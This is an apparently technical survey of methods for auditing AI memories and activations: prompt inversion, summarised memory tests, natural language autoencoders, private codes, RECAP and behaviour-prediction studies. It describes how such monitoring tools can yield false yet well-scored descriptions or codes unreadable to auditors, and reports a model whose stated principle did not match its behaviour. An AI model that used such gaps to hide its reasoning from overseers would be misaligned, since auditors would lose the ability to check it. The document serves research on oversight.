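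The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time, which is possible because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. It tries candidates for the first token until the model's vector matches the observed one, then keeps that token and moves to the next. Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a ten-token prompt takes at most about 1.28 million trials, whereas there are more than $10^{51}$ possible prompts. SIPIT also orders the candidates sensibly, and on average it tried only 0.21% of the vocabulary per token. In tests on ten-token prompts, it recovered every token, taking about nine minutes per prompt.

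SIPIT needs the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently. The theorem also guarantees only that the vectors differ, not by how much. The smallest distance Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 in the last layer but only 0.001 in the first. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no identical vectors at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found some at 4 bits. The pairs that were hardest to tell apart also got closer together as prompts grew longer, which is a concern for memories built from long conversations.

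The theorem covers the vectors that a model computes directly from a prompt. If a memory system then averages them, drops some positions or converts them into a few soft tokens, two different prompts may end up with the same stored memory. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on a model's hidden states, the information is still present. This applies to the exact vectors, but an auditor can use only the information that the available tools can extract. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adopts a more practical standard and calls a model invertible if someone can find a way to invert it.

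The share of prompts recovered exactly depends on how many candidates the search considers. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last-layer states, and 97.5% when they let the search consider more candidates for each token.

Key-value caches can be easier to read than the discussion above suggests. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) fits a linear map from the stored vectors at one layer to the model's word embeddings, then picks the nearest word. This usually identified 50% to 80% of tokens, and at least 20% in the worst layer of any model. In Kimi-VL's first layer, it identified all of them. If a system stores the complete cache of a sentence about penicillin, a very simple decoder could probably recover the word "penicillin".

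### What survives in the notes

Summaries come with no guarantee of this kind. *KVMem* (2026) puts the problem formally: if $C$ is the summarising step, there can be two histories with

$$C(H_1) = C(H_2), \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

If one patient reports a reaction to penicillin and another a reaction to ibuprofen, the model might summarize both as "The patient has a drug allergy." An auditor can read that summary directly, but no tool can recover the drug's name from it.

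The model has to write the summary without access to the questions people will later ask. In a long task it also summarises its own summaries, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each round can lose more information but cannot recover what earlier rounds discarded. To measure the loss, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) uses fact recall, the share of the original facts that someone can still state correctly using the summary. It predicts that exact values and exceptions to general rules, such as a dose or an allergy, will disappear first.

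*MemAudit* tests whether a reader can recover facts about a person from what an assistant wrote down. It uses 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, for 1,550 targets. The characteristics cover skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how the assistant should help. For each one, the simulated user asks for help with an everyday task that might bring it up. Another model rejects tasks that reveal the characteristic directly.

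The assistant works through all 31 tasks and updates its memory as it goes. A reader, the language model GPT-5.4-mini, then tries to fill in each characteristic from the memory alone. GPT-5.4-mini also scores each answer from 0 to 1. The final score is the simple average of the five category scores. The reader takes the test once with the entire memory and once with only the five entries that the system's own search returns for each question.

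| What the system stores | Approximate characters per user | Whole memory | Five entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every turn, word for word | 106,000 | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 47,000 | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 42,000 | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Entries managed by a trained model (Mem-T) | 478,000 | 0.130 | 0.465 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | – |

Mem-T's result was 0.130 because its memory was often too long for the reader to take in, just as forty thousand notes would be too many for a person.

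The word-for-word memory kept everything the user said, yet the reader scored only 0.624 with it. The automatic labels attribute 481 of these failures to memory, meaning that the user had revealed enough but the reader still didn't recover the target. Since the memory held all the text, those failures must come from the reader, the judge or the label. A-Mem and Mem0 did almost as well with less than half the text, so condensing the conversation lowered scores very little for this kind of question. But many of the targets are broad, such as whether someone negotiates firmly, and a test of exact doses might show a larger loss.

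Past events were much harder to recover than preferences. When the reader had the whole memory, the three systems whose memories fit in its context scored 0.76 to 0.77 on preferences and 0.42 to 0.45 on events. A typical target links an event to its consequence, and a note can record the event but omit the consequence. The scores are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen characteristics, because the designers chose ones on which each user had a distinct position.

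### Recovered text and the model's use of it

In *MemAudit*, the assistant completed 99.9% of the tasks even without memory, so success at those tasks does not show that it stored or used anything. But in a separate test, a model's answers fitted the user's persona better when it received the five retrieved entries, scoring 3.72 to 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.39 without them.

Sastre and Rosá found that a model could reproduce a text perfectly from a memory token, but they could not get it to use the content for anything else. NextMem has a milder form of this problem. Zhang and colleagues compared answers that a model gave directly from NextMem's stored vectors with answers it gave after decoding the vectors into text. They ran the same comparison on ICAE, an older compression method that stores 128 vectors, while NextMem stores 15. Another model judged the answers.

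| Questions about | NextMem: vectors | NextMem: decoded text | ICAE: vectors | ICAE: decoded text | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | 32% | 76% | 78% | 71% | 93% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 29% | 54% | 54% | 52% | 70% |
| Chats with an assistant (LongMemEval) | 20% | 54% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

NextMem's reconstructions were more accurate than ICAE's on all three datasets, but the model answered questions far more accurately from ICAE's vectors. The two methods use different base models, so comparing decoded text with vectors within one method is more reliable than comparing the methods with each other. On the assistant chats, NextMem's decoded text contained enough to answer 54% of the questions, but the model could answer only 20% from the vectors themselves. An auditor who read the decoded text would therefore overestimate how much of the stored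 information the model can use.

A good reconstruction score therefore shows that the content is in the memory and that this particular tool can extract it. It takes a different experiment to find out whether a person would question the line about Alice's dietary restrictions, or whether an assistant with those vectors would suggest a dish with peanuts.

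## Explanations scored by rebuilding the vector

A reconstruction test on text requires the original text for comparison. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes a vector in words, rebuilds the vector from that description, and is scored on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Nobody has to know what the vector was supposed to hold, so the method could in principle audit stored vectors whose source conversations are gone. However, the score doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the description, which is what an auditor relies on.

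The experiments below all used activations, not stored memories, and models or software did nearly all of the judging.

### The training loop

Let $h$ be an activation, scaled to length 1. The NLA's verbalizer writes a description $z$, and its reconstructor turns $z$ into a new vector $\hat{h}(z)$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two models together to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

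$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returns the average for every description scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. An FVE of 0.75 means the squared error is a quarter of what returning the average would give.

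Both models start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only the lower layers. An untrained copy writes nonsense when an activation replaces a word embedding, so the researchers first trained both models on explanations written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off snippets of text at random points and asked Claude to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

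The second stage needs no reference descriptions. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds a vector from each one. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the closest copies. The reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it had after the first stage, because nothing else in the objective requires readable English. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became gibberish while FVE kept rising. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

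Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the descriptions become more informative during training. In five tests with known answers, a grader that saw the descriptions did better as FVE rose. Some gains were small; for Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying the source text rose from 83% to 86%. A model with the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so they can compare stages of training but don't show that the NLA reveals anything the text doesn't. The NLA for Opus 4.6 also had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tests, although differences between the Claude models make that comparison hard to interpret.

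They also warn about false details. The NLA described a text about Korean historical records as referring to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a particular source that the text never mentioned. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, because claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. In their runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

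Lek and colleagues, by contrast, found the growth in unsupported details when they reran the training on three open models, where it tracked the rise in FVE. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A model judge rated 76% to 93% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted by the source text, yet a second model given only the descriptions classified the texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time. "Unsupported" includes claims that the text neither states nor rules out, so the share of false claims is lower.

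In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described the text as being about a person's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look a little like Grizzell, so they may have helped the reconstructor despite being wrong.

### One word changed in one description

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives an example of how a false detail can survive this kind of training. The original description makes nine claims about a conversation, including that the conversation concerns trademark compliance. An outside model changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright", which made one claim false and left the other eight unchanged.

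Edits like this barely change the reconstructor's output. Denamganaï measured how much various changes increased the angle between the rebuilt vector and the true activation.

| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim made false, as with "copyright" | 0.06° |
| A light paraphrase that keeps every claim | 1.78° |
| Replacement by the description of another conversation | 23.86° |

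An auditor who trusted the score would prefer a false description in the original words to a true one in slightly different words.

The original descriptions already missed their activations by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moved the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error, which is why the error increased so little. Similarly, someone 22 kilometres from a town who walks 1.6 kilometres sideways ends up only about 58 metres farther away.

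The edit doesn't change the gist of the description, which puts the rebuilt vector in roughly the right place. Training never compares a true description with a false one of the same activation, so a wrong detail lowers the verbalizer's reward only if it makes the rebuilt vector a noticeably worse match for the original. For example, if a patient with a penicillin allergy asks about antibiotics, a description that mentions a drug allergy, a sore throat and a request for advice might earn nearly the same reward whether it names penicillin or ibuprofen.

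Denamganaï separates two abilities that the reconstruction score does not distinguish. Identification means telling which activation a description belongs to, and discrimination means telling a true description of an activation from a false one. To test both, Denamganaï ran 40 conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to get the activations. Denamganaï then used the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge, rebuilding a vector from each candidate description and choosing the description whose vector was closer to the true activation.

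The NLA's description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions of itself with one false claim only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%, from 35 conversations), where guessing would give 50%. Descriptions with a false claim identified the correct activation from among 40 in 94.9% of cases, compared with 95.0% for the originals.

The reconstructor may still work slightly better with true claims than with false ones. Mechanical word swaps that did not deliberately falsify a claim gave results of 48% to 51%, slightly below the 60.2%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

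The 60.2% also depends on Denamganaï's doubtful assumption that the NLA's original description is true. The test counts a rival description as false if its new content does not appear in the conversation. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted by the text. If the descriptions in this test were similar, both descriptions in many pairs were false by the test's own standard, which would pull the result towards 50% however good the judge was.

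Denamganaï presents the result as an upper limit on how much a human monitor could learn from the description, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and had the true activation to compare with. That seems too strong for an auditor who also has the conversation and can look for the word "trademark". Denamganaï acknowledges that such an auditor might solve the whole test and did not run that comparison. The result is more relevant to an auditor who has only the vector and hopes the score will show which details to believe.

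Denamganaï summarises an experiment in which researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that one began by imitating implausible descriptions. That NLA ended with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, but a model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA. The second stage of training had raised its share of plausible claims from 0.08% and lowered the normal NLA's from 21%. The absolute percentages depend on a model judge whose accuracy is uncertain. Still, plausibility differed about tenfold while FVE barely changed, so an auditor who knew only the two FVE scores could not have told which NLA made fewer plausible claims.

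*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* contrasts the reconstruction score with checks that change the model. In an earlier study, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that an internal feature for Texas became active before the answer. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed that check, but it could still get a good reconstruction score, because an NLA's reconstructor is trained to rebuild the vector from whatever its verbalizer writes.

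NLAs can be checked this way too. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, ending it with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of an earlier activation already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model's new line ended in "mouse" or "house". The planned rhyme in the description was therefore connected to what the model wrote. But the description also quoted lines that were not in the prompt, and the experiment did not test those.

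### Flipping one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports an audit of 1,517 specific claims made by Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each claim $c$ in a description $z$, a model wrote a version $z_{\neg c}$ with only that claim changed to a false alternative. The audit then measured how far the reconstruction score $r$ fell:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\neg c})$$

The score is scaled so that a mismatched activation gets 0 and a perfect copy gets 1. If changing a claim lowers the score by more than a set threshold, the claim is "grounded", meaning that the reconstruction depends on it.

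The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The share was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. These are lower bounds because the test recovered the topic only 28% of the time in a control where the activation was known to encode it. If the test misses specific claims equally often, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

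The edits can distort such an audit. One model changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of its edits and often rewrote surrounding text in the others. These extra changes made claims look grounded about seven times as often as they should have. The audit used another model, Gemma-4-12B, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time, and discarded the invalid ones.

Larger changes to the descriptions confirmed that the score depended mainly on their general meaning. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of the score, and masking words such as "the" and "of" preserved 85%. Shuffling the words preserved 37%, and masking the content words preserved only 4%. So reconstruction depends on a rough indication of what the text is about, but little on any one detail.

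The activation itself may be part of the problem. A linear probe's chance-corrected accuracy was about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the text's general topic. The study concludes that most of the missing details are absent from the activation, but a model's exact activations have been proved to differ for every prompt, so it is safer to say that these tools could not extract the details. For 316 false claims whose correct answer was a single token, applying the model's own output step at the layer the NLA read ranked that token in the top 50 in 0.6% of cases, compared with 10.1% at a layer near the end. Even a much more careful verbalizer might therefore have had few details to report from that one vector.

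### Private codes

A claim can matter to the reconstruction and still be false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* shows this with small models trained on invented stories. Software generated each story by filling a template with a name, a place, an object and other details, so the right answers were known exactly.

In one story, a character called Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described her as being at the market with a mirror, and its reconstruction score was 0.94. Replacing "market" with another place lowered the score by 0.10, and replacing "mirror" with another object lowered it by 0.11. Replacing "Mia", the only correct detail of the three, lowered it by only 0.01. The reconstructor was using the false words as signals for something in the activation, a convention between verbalizer and reconstructor that the study calls a private code.

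Private codes appeared in all five runs with standard training, across two kinds of story. One code used a detail that the story had not yet revealed when the researchers recorded the activation, so the activation could not have contained it. An auditor would read "mirror" as a report about the story, but the reconstructor had learned to treat it as part of a code.

The study exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with an independently trained one that had never seen this verbalizer's output. With the original reconstructor, between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded positions were grounded. With the independent one, between 8% and 23% were, while true claims stayed grounded. If the independent reconstructor were just worse, the true claims would have lost their grounding too.

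Denamganaï looked for a private code in a released NLA and did not find one. An outside model reworded 60 descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt vector by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, and the reworded descriptions picked out their own activations as well as the originals did. Shuffling the words moved the vector by 15.2% of that distance, so word order mattered more than word choice. About 5% of the rewordings moved it by over a quarter of the distance, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

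Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly. In another experiment that Denamganaï cites, one model's reconstructor could use descriptions written by a different model's verbalizer. The switch caused a loss equivalent to 20% to 60% of the gain from the second stage of training. Much of the content must therefore be in ordinary language that both models can use.

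Different test conditions could explain the different findings. The invented stories used small vocabularies, with 12 possible places and 12 possible objects in Mia's case, so the pair could easily assign new meanings to words. A released NLA has to describe almost any text, and its reconstructor starts with broad knowledge of English. But paraphrase tests, which can find codes in the choice or order of words, may miss codes built from false meanings. If "mirror" stands for "compass", a French translation would use "miroir", and the reconstructor might decode that just as well. Flipping single claims would detect such codes. So few specific claims were grounded in the released NLA that these codes cannot have been common there, unless the test was too insensitive to detect them.

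### Longer training

Training an NLA for longer should make it more useful to auditors if the score is a good guide to usefulness. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained four versions of the method three times each, for 500 steps, and tested the descriptions throughout training. Mossing also worked on the original NLA.

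In the first 100 steps, every test score improved sharply. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising but two of the scores fell. One test measured whether the NLA's descriptions revealed when a passage of prose was written, which Qwen3-8B could usually judge better from the descriptions than from the passage itself. In the other, the model had to answer maths problems without written working, and a judge checked whether the description mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula. Scores stayed roughly flat for revealing the age of a blog's author and whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The NLA kept improving at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

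Bazzani and Mossing suggest that some useful information contributes little to rebuilding the vector, so more training replaces it with information that contributes more. Their descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, which left limited room for both. They think the other scores may have stayed flat because the activations contain little of the information. The falling scores mean that an NLA's best checkpoint for one question may not be the one with the highest FVE, but they don't prove that reconstruction harms auditing in general.

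They also tested a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs, which read activations from 12 positions at once, reached about 0.8, but its output shared runs of 11.2 tokens on average with the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. An NLA could therefore get a respectable score largely by quoting. As with other readers that restate their input, the quotes would help only an auditor who did not have the conversation.

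### Repairs to the test

The simplest fix is to stop relying on FVE alone. Denamganaï recommends comparing each description with alternatives that are equally specific but contain a false claim, because an NLA can score perfectly on identification and still perform near chance on this harder test. Writing these alternatives takes care, because a judge confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of those meant to falsify one claim. Many of the others only replaced a word with a near-synonym, such as "benefits" with "advantages".

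Denamganaï also proposes training NLAs to score true descriptions above such rivals, but has not tried it. There is weak evidence that a better scoring method could help. A small probe on the reconstructor's output separated original descriptions from altered ones with an area under the curve of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the usual score. But the altered versions kept their meaning, so the probe may only have learned to detect rewording.

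Flipping one claim at a time gives an auditor more detail by showing which parts of a description the reconstruction depends on. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* found that replacing a claim's words with neutral filler and scoring the description again takes less work and agrees almost perfectly with flipping. Neither method can establish whether a claim is true, because a false claim such as "mirror" would pass both, so an auditor would still need another source to check the claim against.

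The audit works less well as a training target. When the study rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims, the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange sentences in ways that raised its reward, but the share of grounded claims in the separate audit did not measurably change. Having a truth judge choose the best of five descriptions only lowered the rate of false claims from 74.7% to 68.8%, because accurate descriptions were rare among the five.

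An independent reconstructor can reveal private codes. With standard training on the invented stories, replacing the original reconstructor lowered the score by 0.17 to 0.38. A large drop suggests that the original pair developed its own conventions. A small drop is less reassuring, because a second reconstructor that also relied on the gist would probably miss "copyright" too.

### Repairs to the training

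Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer directly for accuracy. During 50 extra steps at the end of training, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and with several continuations the model might write. It gave high marks for specific, correct claims and low marks for errors. These marks accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA mentioned artificially added concepts less often.

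Applying a penalty for false claims throughout training had a worse effect, because it made the explanations vaguer. One source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA with the penalty described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. This description is less likely to be wrong but much less informative. In a medical case, the penalty might lead the NLA to replace "allergic to ibuprofen" with "some medical concern", which would remove the error without telling the auditor about the penicillin allergy. Even the 50-step version's vagueness rating rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

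This reward also covers only what the judge can check. Claims about the model's inner state did not affect the reward, although those are often the claims an auditor with the full transcript would want an NLA for.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that squared error rewards a description only for narrowing down the average of the possible activations. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that fit a description, the smallest error that a reconstructor can achieve with vectors of length 1 is

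$$2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half of the possibilities. But east and west cancel, so the average is still zero and the smallest error is still 2, the same as with no description. The verbalizer gets no reward for this true and useful information.

The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points roughly north-east, "east or west" now helps because it rules out north. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims and producing fewer writing defects. Because it rewards descriptions for helping to predict the activation, not for being true, a false word that improves the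 prediction can still earn a reward.

The most ambitious repair changes the model that produces the vectors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* calls its method RECAP. The developer chooses some content in advance and adds small linear predictors that try to recover it from an activation while the model trains. The model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$$

where the first term is its ordinary error at predicting text, the second is the predictors' error, and $w$ sets the balance. The model has to keep the chosen content in a form that a simple probe can read. To check this, the study used freshly fitted probes instead of the predictors from training.

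On the invented stories, new NLAs then described the chosen details correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The description of Mia's story now included "forest" and "compass". The study also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small real language model, choosing 64 common words. Fresh probes detected these words with an area under the curve of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the untreated model. RECAP did not measurably worsen the model's text prediction. When the NLA's description placed one of the words in the recent text, it was correct 44% of the time, up from 6% before. The probe therefore detected the words much more reliably than the NLA did, even though the developers had deliberately made this content readable.

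On the RECAP model, the probe also detected false words chosen to game the reconstruction score. The study replaced a true word in a description with the false word that lowered the score least, which removed about 87% of the penalty for a random false word. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an area under the curve of 0.95, compared with 0.51 on the untreated model, which is about chance.

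RECAP has to be part of the model's training, and its benefit is limited to the content chosen for it. For words outside the list, the probe on the RECAP model did no better than the one on the untreated model. When training continued without the predictors, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps, but using them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

A hospital that knew it would need to audit drug allergies could, in principle, ask for a memory system trained this way, although the study tested only activations. But the probe might read a version of the fact that the assistant doesn't use. In the study, altering the activations that held the chosen content barely changed RECAP models' behaviour.

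## Predicting what the model will do from its memory

An auditor might find the penicillin entry and read it correctly, but the assistant might still suggest amoxicillin. In a behaviour-prediction test, the auditor has to predict what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs.

A correct forecast doesn't show that the memory helped. Most people would guess that a medical assistant will tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, whatever its notes contain. Researchers therefore collect two predictions. The observer first sees a request $x$, the model's answer $y$ and a changed request $x_{\text{cf}}$, and predicts the answer to the changed request. The observer then predicts again with some extra material $e$. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate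 Equally*, write this as

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \Delta = \text{Score}^{(2)} - \text{Score}^{(1)}$$

where $P$ is the observer and $\Delta$ is the uplift. In most studies the extra material is an explanation that the model wrote, but it could just as well be a stored note or a reader's description of a vector.

The idea of testing explanations by having people predict a model's behaviour is older than language models that can explain themselves. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) lists two such tasks. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. Later researchers mostly use "counterfactual"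 for the simpler task of predicting the model's answer to a changed input.

Hase and Bansal ran such tests with people on five methods of explaining a classifier. They found clear benefits in only two cases. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simpler model, helped with tabular data, and a method based on prototypes helped in counterfactual tests. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped. Asking auditors how useful they find a reader therefore can't replace testing their forecasts.

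*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied the idea to explanations written by language models and distinguished precision from generality. An explanation is precise if the predictions people draw from it match the model's behaviour, and general if it lets them predict anything beyond the original case. "Did not suggest amoxicillin for the sore throat in May" could be perfectly precise, but "allergic to penicillin" covers far more of the assistant's future answers. If an observer concludes that the explanation doesn't settle a new case, the paper counts that separately from a wrong prediction.

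### Explanations in the model's own words

An earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question. The volunteers predicted again after reading GPT-4's explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the accuracy gain. Because confidence rose much more than accuracy, asking auditors how sure they feel may be a poor way to measure legibility.

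Some volunteers did worse because an explanation was persuasive but irrelevant. One read an explanation comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Others did well when the explanation stated a rule they could apply directly to the follow-up.

Two language models did the same task and appeared to benefit much more than people did. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15. These averages cover explanations from three models, including GPT-4. The model judges also had to decide first whether the material allowed a prediction, which may have lowered their starting scores. On the items that people had answered, the model judge gave the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, so the gains of 15 and 30 points are weak evidence of how much people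 would gain.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, adjust the uplift for how much room the observer had to improve. Their normalized simulatability gain is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, and the NSG is 30%. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations misled the observer.

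Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked 18 models to classify them, for example by whether a patient had heart disease. The changed input was another real record that differed in at most two respects. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Across 7,000 pairs of records, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, depending on the model under study, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 36.5%.

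This average includes some badly misleading explanations. For the ten models in the researchers' breakdown, all five predictors were wrong in between 6% and 15% of cases despite having the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. An auditor who found that principle in a stored note would probably have made the same wrong prediction as the five predictors.

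An explanation can also help for reasons that have little to do with the model it describes. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, to between 28.0% and 33.2%. Hong and Roth saw a larger drop in their comparison of explanation types, where GPT-5-mini predicted answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama's step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by 18.2 on average for two other models. Much of the help came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. A test of memory needs a similar control, in which some auditors receive the model's memory of a different but comparable patient. If that helps them nearly as much, the uplift mostly reflects general medical information.

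Telling the predictor which sentence of the passage had most influenced the answer raised exact matches by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential words changed them by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. A reader that extracts a few correct but isolated words from a vector might therefore do little to improve an auditor's predictions.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools that read activations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. The observers were themselves models, and the activations came from ordinary conversations, not from a stored memory. It is still the most thorough test of such tools on behaviour that nobody had deliberately instilled in the model.

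CHIVE, an automated procedure, starts mainly from real chatbot conversations. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single answer shows the behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the target model answers 30 more times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the same question to every answer.

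In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, this function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names suggested an upper and a lower limit, although the code did not use them that way.

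Each edit becomes a claim that it would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard everything in between, so that random variation rarely decides a label. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each edit worth trying. A model that was not given the outcome wrote the description of each edit, which kept the wording from revealing the answer.

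Karvonen and colleagues used only the measured changes as the answer key, because the investigator's written explanation of the behaviour may be partly wrong. They also removed claims with a vague cause, edits that changed several things at once and results that did not recur on a second run. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained, about half of them true.

The main observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In other runs, it could also call one of three readers up to five times. The activation oracle answered questions about a chosen stretch of the transcript. The NLA described the activations at up to 32 positions per call. The sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 positions, with a short label for each. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other observers. The scores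 below are areas under the curve, where guessing would score 0.5.

| What the observer had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No reader improved on the transcript-only baseline, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same when the target was Qwen3-8B, when the observer could make two or ten calls instead of five, and when the researchers put back the claims they had removed. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help.

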